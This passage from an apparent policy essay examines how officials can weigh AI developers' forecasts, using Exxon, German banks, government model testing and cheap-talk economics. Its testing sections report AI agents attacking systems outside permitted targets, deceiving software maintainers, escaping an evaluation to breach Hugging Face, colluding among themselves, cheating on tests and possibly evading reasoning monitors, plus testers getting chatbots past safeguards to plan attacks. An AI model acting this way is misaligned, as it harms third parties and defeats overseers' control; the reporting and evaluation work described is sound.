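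The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same questions of subject experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on earlier questions. Both groups have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, both thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, collects predictions from anyone who registers and sets the criteria for resolving each question in advance.

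The evidence is too thin to conclude that company leaders expect too much, outsiders expect too little, and the truth lies in between. A panel that was wrong about a mathematics contest might have been right about code at Anthropic, and Amodei might have forecast the contest well. A fair comparison would ask both for a probability on the same question on the same day. An official could easily arrange this by asking a developer to answer a few of the panel's questions before a briefing.

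### Forecasts that companies can make come true

A developer that predicts its own use of AI can help make the prediction come true by telling its engineers to use more of it. Redwood Research notes that staff may also use AI as much as possible to learn how it works and to try out the company's product. The share of code written by AI then rises faster than output, because AI also makes it easy to produce code of little value. Redwood guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive.

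OpenAI's account of the summer of 2026 shows how much a company's own decisions can affect what it is forecasting. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with heavier restrictions. On 7 August it tightened security again for Astra, its most capable model. In the following week, according to OpenAI, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. A forecast of Astra's progress based on the June trend would have been wrong for reasons unrelated to the technology. When the company reaches a target it set itself, the result partly reflects foresight and partly the effort it put into reaching the target.

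Companies are also poor judges of some of their own results. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output from Mythos, but Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic also measures the share of coding sessions that succeed, using Claude to judge the outcomes. OpenAI likewise uses an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions and leaves out those with uncertain outcomes. These may be sensible ways to process thousands of sessions, but outsiders can't tell how often the AI is wrong or whether its errors favour the company.

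Forecasters make their record look better than it was when they recall only their successes. In the same talk, Amodei recalled that in 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both things happened, but he did not mention any failed predictions, and a list of successes compiled afterwards is weak evidence of accuracy without the failures. The press has the opposite effect because it picks out the boldest version of each claim, as it did with the forecast about code.

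### Exxon's private projections

Outsiders cannot compare what researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI privately expected with what the companies' executives said in public. Historians and climate scientists have made this comparison for the oil company ExxonMobil. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) tested every known warming projection that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003.

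The researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications, and found 16 temperature projections in 12 of them. Twelve of the projections came from models that company scientists built or ran, usually with academic colleagues, and the rest came from outside research that those scientists had passed on to management. For each projection, the researchers fitted one straight line to the projected temperatures and another to the observed temperatures, in most cases from the year of publication to 2019. They counted the projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes included zero. Ten of the 16 met this standard, while two overestimated warming and four underestimated it.

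A projection can fail that test even if its author understood the climate perfectly, because people may burn more or less fuel than the author assumed. The second test allows for this. It uses the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, which for carbon dioxide is approximately

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C₁/C₀) watts per square metre,

where C₀ is the concentration at the start and C₁ the concentration later. Doubling the concentration gives about 3.7. The researchers therefore multiplied each projection's warming per unit of forcing by 3.7, which gives the warming it implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and compared this with the observed value. On this test 12 of the 16 passed. If each graph or table counts once, however many scenarios it contains, the results are 10 out of 12 on the first test and 9 out of 12 on the second. These counts are the source of the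 paper's headline that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate.

Exxon's scientists projected warming about as accurately as academic and government scientists did. Their projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, against 0.19°C for 18 academic and government models. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with the errors from assuming no change. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than assuming no change scores zero. The Exxon projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%. The predictions that NASA scientist James Hansen gave to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the scenario.

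The company's leaders said something very different in public. An internal memo of 1988 set out a strategy to emphasise uncertainty in the science. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models", and in 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent". The company's scientists had reported uncertainty of about 21% either way in their projections. This was slightly more than the 16% in academic work, but far too little to allow for no human-caused warming. They had also expected human-caused warming to be detectable by 2000, give or take five years. In 2004 the company was still telling the public that scientific uncertainty limited its ability to determine the human role.

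Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for divestment, so they are not neutral. Their sources are public, though, so a critic could repeat the calculations. They could only study documents that had come to light, which is a more serious limitation.

Some of what Exxon knew was in print, although the case is often told as one of secret knowledge. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed publications. The projection with the highest score, 99%, appeared in a 1985 volume published by the US Department of Energy. Officials there could have used Exxon's best forecast from their own department's publication and ignored the chief executive. They could also have asked academics, who knew as much. Both options are more limited for officials who deal with frontier AI developers, because the developers' internal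 forecasts are mostly unpublished and outsiders lack the data to make equally good ones.

Comparison with an assumption of no change is also a fairer way to judge Amodei's forecast about code. Suppose the share at Anthropic started at 3%, a guess at what "low single digits" means. After seven months it was about 50%, so his forecast of 90% was off by 40 percentage points, while an assumption of no change would have been off by 47. The skill score is 1 − 40/47, or about 15%. By May 2026, taking the share as 80%, the errors were 10 and 77 points, and the score was about 87%. The calculation is crude because it mixes two sources and judges the forecast at a date it was never meant for. Still, it suggests that the forecast would have been a poor guide for an official preparing for the autumn of 2025 but a fairly good one for the middle of 2026.

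### German banks' estimates of risk

California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on AI policy in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also draws on other industries, with case studies of energy and consumer products. It favours building on an industry's expertise while adding strong, independent checks on its safety claims and risk assessments. German banking had a roughly similar arrangement after 2007, and its record shows how much such checks can miss.

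Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. The international rules known as Basel II let a bank use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and the bank had to show it had already used the model internally for at least three years. It then had to validate the model every year.

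Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the results in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022), using loan records from Germany's central bank. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 large ones, which held about half of the loans, chose the new approach. These banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. This created a natural experiment. Two banks might lend to the same firm in the same year and both estimate its probability of default, but only one estimate would affect how much capital its bank needed.

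Banks' estimates of default probability were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates affected capital requirements. For a typical firm with a default probability of 0.38%, a bank would report between 0.27% and 0.30%, and its capital requirement would be 12.5% to 17.5% lower. Losses on loans whose estimates affected capital were at least as high as on other loans, so the outcomes did not support the lower estimates. Behn and colleagues found in an earlier version of the paper that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

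The banks probably knew the loans were riskier than they reported. They charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that the people setting the rates saw the risk. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of estimates, because the researchers had to infer interest rates and could do so for only part of the sample. But the underreporting was also greatest where it helped the bank most, for instance when the bank was short of capital, and honest mistakes would probably not follow that pattern.

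Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud, and estimates for existing loans did not suddenly fall when those loans moved to the new rules. The problem was worst in loans made after the reform. For loans from the first 12 months after it, estimates fell short of actual defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans from the 12 months before, and in 2010 by about one point more. The researchers compare this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. A model that had worked well for three years, while nothing depended on its estimates, became less accurate once lower estimates saved the banks money.

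Exxon's executives contradicted its scientists' accurate forecasts, so anyone who read both could see the conflict. In the German case, the official number itself was shaded, and the price was more informative. An official dealing with a frontier developer might likewise learn more from how much computing power the company has ordered than from its executives' predictions, although a company can also order the wrong amount, as Anthropic did when it misjudged its growth.

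Shading this small is very hard to detect without a lot of data. Among 10,000 firms with a true default probability of 0.38%, about 38 would fail in a year, while the lower estimates imply 27 to 30. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about six, and by more in a recession, when firms fail together. The researchers could detect the gap because they had records from many banks over several years. Frontier developers have made only a handful of forecasts whose dates have passed, in different units and on different subjects, so an official could not tell from that record whether they were shading their estimates by a quarter.

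## Tests by governments and independent evaluators

A government that can test a model itself doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do. Tests can't show whether a forecast is right, but developers usually base their forecasts on claims about their current models, and officials who can check those claims have less to take on trust. Repeated tests also give officials their own evidence of how capabilities are changing over time.

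### How a pre-release test works

A test begins with an agreement about access to the model. In Britain and the United States these agreements are voluntary, so a developer unhappy with one evaluation can withhold its next model. Doing so would probably draw suspicion, at least if the refusal became public.

The developer then gives evaluators a version of the model, which may differ from the one customers get. OpenAI says that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

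The developer and the testers also have to agree on which safeguards stay on. Many public models run alongside classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. If an attack fails while the classifiers are on, the testers may not know whether the model lacked the skill or a classifier stopped it. Tests with the classifiers off measure the model's underlying ability, while tests with them on measure what an ordinary user could get from it. An official who compares results from the two kinds of test will misjudge the danger.

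UK AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, each testing a skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps. The testers write a prompt that gives the model its goal and lists the systems it may attack. They run each task several times, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt, and they cap the number of tokens (fragments of text) it may use. The cap affects the score. When UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on its ranges in April, the best model was still improving as it approached the limit.

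Evaluators also have to read the transcripts, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer can score as well as one that has the skill being tested. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The results may reach the developer, ministers and the public at different times. UK AISI published its study of GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI published the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Britain's prime minister saw the December findings on GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did, but the model had by then been on sale for two weeks. The public may therefore not learn the results of a pre-release test until after the launch, even if a minister learns them in time.

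### Mythos and the cyber ranges

When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, it was making a claim about its own product that also served as advertising. UK AISI's evaluation was the main public check on that claim. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos also completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones, a cyber range that UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Across all ten, it completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is more informative than the number of complete attacks because it also reflects how far the model got in the seven failed attempts.

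These results confirmed part of Anthropic's claim. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access to them. It couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test ranges had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

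In June, an unnamed American official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during an exercise with intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. If so, Mythos was useful against better-protected targets than the ones UK AISI used. But finding a flaw is easier than completing an attack, and outsiders can't check an anonymous account the way they can check a published test.

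UK AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos by mid-May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The gain on The Last Ones, from three successes to six, is weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, with nine successes in 20 attempts between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that range before.

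The institute's estimates of the trend have not held up well either. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The first rate implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, and the second 5.9-fold. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* notes that this could have been a one-time jump.

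UK AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The designers of the earlier ranges had planted a route for an attacker to find, but Zero Energy had no planted route. The institute spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, the institute announced that two models had solved it.

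| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Not solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of reliability under the conditions of the test, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time.

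The test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists UK AISI's caveats. The developers' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and one important Windows protection was disabled because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than the designers intended. But UK AISI considers the results a minimum, since a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided.

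Irregular, a security company that OpenAI describes as a safety partner, also found a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved an elite challenge. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, which suggests that the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for AI.

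UK AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy complicates the case for relying on independent evaluators. The institute had tested leading models from several companies and had no product to sell, yet it expected slower progress than occurred. Amodei, in his forecast about code, had expected faster progress than occurred. Independent evaluators have one less motive to shade their forecasts, but that doesn't make them able to predict progress accurately.

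### Attacks outside the permitted targets

In September, UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its instructions. OpenAI had reported that, overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reviewers flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times over 54,218 tasks in one of the company's simulations, compared with 73 times for Sol.

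UK AISI got the opposite ranking. It gave the models a security exercise in a simulated environment, with their cyber classifiers off, and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted targets. This kind of attack involves tampering with software that the victim relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

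Both rankings can be right, because a model can misbehave less often than another overall but more often in a specific situation. OpenAI's simulation covered tens of thousands of tasks, and serious misbehaviour was rare for both models. UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to build a situation in which one kind of misbehaviour was likely. OpenAI's figure was more relevant to an official deciding whether Astra was generally better behaved, but an official responsible for a cyber agency that wanted to use Astra would have needed UK AISI's. The British test showed where OpenAI's claim could mislead. OpenAI had already moved some way towards the same view on 9 September, when it added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

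The main weakness of UK AISI's study is that Astra may have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently. The institute had accidentally acquired some evidence from outside a simulation. Between 25 and 28 July, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents on the live internet during 122 attempts at two of its cyber challenges, according to the technical paper that Simon Willison quotes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake identities and tried unsuccessfully to deceive people who maintain real software. UK AISI knows of no harm.

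OpenAI explains that the prompt had named the permitted networks and put several other systems out of bounds. But UK AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It has since tightened its security and ran the December tests offline. These changes make an accident less likely, but they also make the test less realistic. An evaluator that tests dangerous models in-house also takes on some of the developer's problems in containing them.

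### The attack on Hugging Face

An investigation after an incident can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. In July, OpenAI agents escaped an internal cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible. METR, the testing organisation, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August, the same day as reports by OpenAI and Redwood Research.

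METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and only secondarily to steal the answers. METR's report confirmed OpenAI's account of where the attack came from and explained how the agents had worked together. Because the reports came out together, it is hard to say how much the public would have learned from OpenAI alone.

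The message counts are more certain than the conclusion about motive, which relies partly on the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's own tests of Astra suggest that models of its class can evade monitoring of their written reasoning, at least when researchers instruct them to. Like other investigators of this kind, METR also depended on the company for records, and could examine only those that existed and that it could get. An air accident investigator, by contrast, can recover the wreckage without the airline's help.

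### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, avoided this dependence by not telling the companies about its tests. In spring 2026 its investigators used paid accounts to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok under the same safeguards as ordinary customers. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about an explosive device and two to one about the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, MeriTalk reports. The GAO released its findings on 18 November.

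The GAO consulted experts, visited sites and concluded that the resulting plans were "largely viable". The plans contained errors, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the GAO didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from theirs. Anthropic objected that without a comparison with someone who used only other sources, the tests couldn't show how much the AI had helped. The GAO accepted that such a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the study's scope. It also agreed that four tests were too few to rank the products.

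None of the developers had claimed that its safeguards were unbreakable. Anthropic told the GAO that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can fail. The GAO showed that a patient customer could get past all the layers before the company stopped them. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

The companies' own statistics can hide the risk from repeated attempts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts and found that about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. If a safeguard works 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it holds through 300 attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An official who hears that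 a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests should ask how likely it is to comply when someone keeps trying.

All four companies said they had improved their products since the spring. OpenAI reran the old prompts on GPT-6 Astra and reported that it refused more often, including on the prompts that had produced three responses the company admitted fell short of its policies. No independent evaluator has verified this result. The rerun was also an easier test than the original, because it only repeated prompts that had worked on the old model and did not adapt to the new refusals as a real user would.

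Earlier tests by UK AISI had similar results. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's testers found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a general one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. These results support both developers who tell officials that safeguards are getting better and critics who say that determined people can still get past them.

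The GAO's published findings don't identify which product gave which answers. This protects the public, but it also prevents members of Congress from using the findings to judge a particular company's briefing. Anthropic asked the GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results, a reasonable request whether it wanted to fix the fault or dispute it.

### The American testing centre

Covert tests can reach only products on the market. For unreleased models, the American government depends chiefly on CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. AP reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Computing for a test can be inexpensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a dozen such runs cost roughly $2,000. Most of the expense is paying people to spend months building a range and reading transcripts, and developers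 can usually pay them far more than a government can. CAISSI's funding for 2027 was also unsettled. In late November Congress was deadlocked over spending, with a deadline of 11 December, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

In April the White House forced out the centre's director, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he took over, and some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, became acting director and still held the post when AP reported on the centre on 8 November.

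In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. The White House also had the centre take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes a struggle within the administration over who should control testing. The centre kept testing and sharing results within government. In July, UK AISI published on its website a joint assessment with the centre of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In August, Congress began asking about the halt, and in November the centre still wasn't publishing its research.

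OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre and increase its funding. That is mild evidence that the company didn't fear its findings, but developers also have reasons to like a small, voluntary civilian tester. The likely alternative was a larger role for security agencies, which might be slower to approve a release.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on 12 October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Two former officials told AP that by 8 November the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings awkward for the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could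 happen, and outsiders would struggle to tell while the reports remain secret.

The rules for testing have also been kept secret. The June executive order called for a framework for testing how well advanced models can hack, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had finished it on time. Companies may choose whether to take part. On 10 September, CBS News found that the White House had still not released the text, and it is unclear whether it has since. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers, what counts as a dangerous result or whether a developer that fails a test has to do anything about it. A company's statement that its model went through government testing may therefore be true but provide very little information.

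### Britain's access to American models

Britain has a larger and more open testing body than the United States but no major developer of its own. In September, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

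In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. In The Indian Express's account, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not say whether Mythos 5.1 was also being tested. He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The December results show that the institute had received at least one of OpenAI's newest models before its release. It is still uncertain whether Britain has regained access to every leading model, and an American administration could ask companies to withhold the next one.

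With CAISI publishing no test results, UK AISI became the main source of published government tests of American models. A member of Congress without a security clearance could learn more about GPT-6 Astra's hacking from UK AISI than from the Commerce Department. If the US government restricted British access to American models, its own legislators would also be able to find out less about them.

### Embedded evaluators and auditors

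Pre-release tests give evaluators a few weeks with a nearly finished model. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with continuing access to its systems and staff, and could see the training results, internal use and accidents that tests of finished models miss. METR's David Rein did something similar for three weeks, attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. UK AISI also has a team that tests frontier companies' internal monitors.

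In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators from outside the company. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. It is unclear whether either company had such evaluators in place by early December. A serious test of the pledges is whether the companies name the evaluators, let them see models during training and allow them to publish criticism. An evaluator who needs a company's consent to publish may still improve the company's safety, but can do little to help officials judge the company's advice.

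A third-party auditor has the narrower job of checking whether a company meets a stated standard. The White House accord of 29 September calls for the companies to hire their own outside auditors by the end of December, so it is too early to say whether they have kept that commitment. Accountants and credit-rating agencies have long worked under the same arrangement, and the worry is that an auditor who reports bad news will lose the client.

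Economists have tested this worry in a randomised trial. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the trial, which was run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to commission a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For two years, about half of the 473 plants in the trial kept this system, and the rest got a new one.

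Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one. A central fund, rather than the plant, paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' measurements.

The reports produced under the old system were largely worthless. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors were inventing figures. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by a modest amount, about 0.21 standard deviations, apparently because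 they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

The trial changed assignment, pay and rechecking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. That limits its lessons for AI policymakers, because the accord's auditors could be paid from a common fund fairly easily, but random assignment would be harder with so few qualified firms. The auditors in Gujarat also had an objective quantity to measure, the particulate matter in smoke, and a numerical limit to compare it with. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a company's safeguards are "adequate", and two honest auditors could disagree about that.

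Rechecking may be the easiest part of the Gujarat example to copy. A regulator could pick some of an auditor's tests at random and have a second team repeat them, as the engineers there did. The second team would need the same version of the model, the same safeguards and the same token budget. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether different results came from a false report or from a change in the model or test conditions. Developers would have to keep each audited version available, even months after replacing it.

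## When an official should believe an adviser with an interest

Nobody can yet measure next year's AI model, so an official can't check a forecast about it the way a second team can check an auditor's measurements. The official has to judge the forecast from what was said, some idea of what the speaker knows, and a guess about what the speaker wants. Since the early 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of this situation to work out how much a careful listener can learn. These models are far simpler than any real briefing, and some of their assumptions fail for AI, but they show when an official has good reason to treat the same statement from two people differently, and when doing so is a mistake.

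### Advice that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an informed adviser can convey through cheap talk to someone whose decision affects them both. Their standard example applies easily to AI. A developer knows how safe its next model is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The official knows only that every value is equally likely, and must choose how freely the company may release the model, on the same scale. The official wants the freedom to match the safety, and counts the loss as the square of the gap between them, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. The developer wants more freedom than the official would ideally grant, by an amount b that both sides know.

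Suppose b is 0.1. If the official believed exact figures, a developer that saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would add another 0.1, and the figures would soon mean nothing. The developer can still convey some information by reporting only which of several ranges the value falls in. This works if a developer that sees a value exactly on the border between two ranges doesn't care which one it reports, because developers that see values on either side then have no reason to lie.

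With one border, at a, an official who hears "low" acts at the middle of the lower range, a/2, and one who hears "high" acts at (1 + a)/2. A developer on the border wants a + b, so it is indifferent if a + b lies halfway between the two actions:

a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b.

For b = 0.1, the border is at 0.3, and the official acts at 0.15 or 0.65. A developer that sees 0.3 wants the official to act at 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. Three ranges are impossible because each has to be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4. Even if the lowest had no length, the other two would need 0.4 and 0.8, a total of 1.2, which is more than the whole scale.

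Without advice, the official's expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. With advice, it falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The message "low" narrows the official's estimate of the model's safety to a range of 0.3, while "high" narrows it only to a range of 0.7, so the official learns more from an admission that hurts the developer than from a reassurance.

| Developer's bias, b | What the developer can convey | Official's expected squared error | Error if the developer decides |
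|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Four ranges, with borders at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | Two ranges, with a border at 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | Two ranges, with a border at 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.4 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.160 |

At a bias of 0.25 the border reaches zero, and from there on the official can learn nothing from what the developer says. Below that level, the official can learn something, but only if they expect the developer's statements to be informative. If officials ignore everything a developer says, the developer may as well talk at random, and then the officials are right to ignore it. Crawford and Sobel show that if both sides settle on the most informative way of talking, the official does better as the two sides' preferences grow closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes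 in the proof of the main theorem but confirmed the theorem.

The last column gives the error when the official lets the developer decide. That error is b², which is smaller than the error with advice until b reaches about 0.29. This is a reasonable argument for self-regulation, but only if the official knows that the bias is small. An official who hands over the decision thinking b is 0.1, when it is really 0.4, will have nearly twice the error of one who decides without advice.

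The developer also loses by not being believed. At b = 0.1 its expected loss is 0.041, but if it could commit to telling the truth, the official would act on the exact figure and the developer would lose only 0.01. So a company may have a selfish reason to let in evaluators who would make lying difficult.

A company's bias also varies by question. A developer has little reason to mislead officials about how long a cyber evaluation takes, but a strong reason to slant its answer about whether its own release should wait. An official's overall trust in the company may therefore be a poor guide to how far to believe either answer.

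### Evidence that the developer can withhold

Cheap talk, in which advisers can say anything, is the worst case. Developers can also show officials test results, logs and other records that are hard to fake. Economists study these with a different family of models, in which advisers can withhold information but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes both families.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who may conceal any fact about a product but may not misreport it. He noted that a regulated firm is in the same position with its regulator. In an AI version, a model's score on a safety test is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If officials treat silence as an average score of 50, every developer that scored above 50 will publish. Silence then means a score below 50, or 25 on average, so every developer that scored above 25 will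 publish too. The argument repeats until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Officials who assume the worst about silence, which Milgrom calls extreme scepticism, therefore learn every score.

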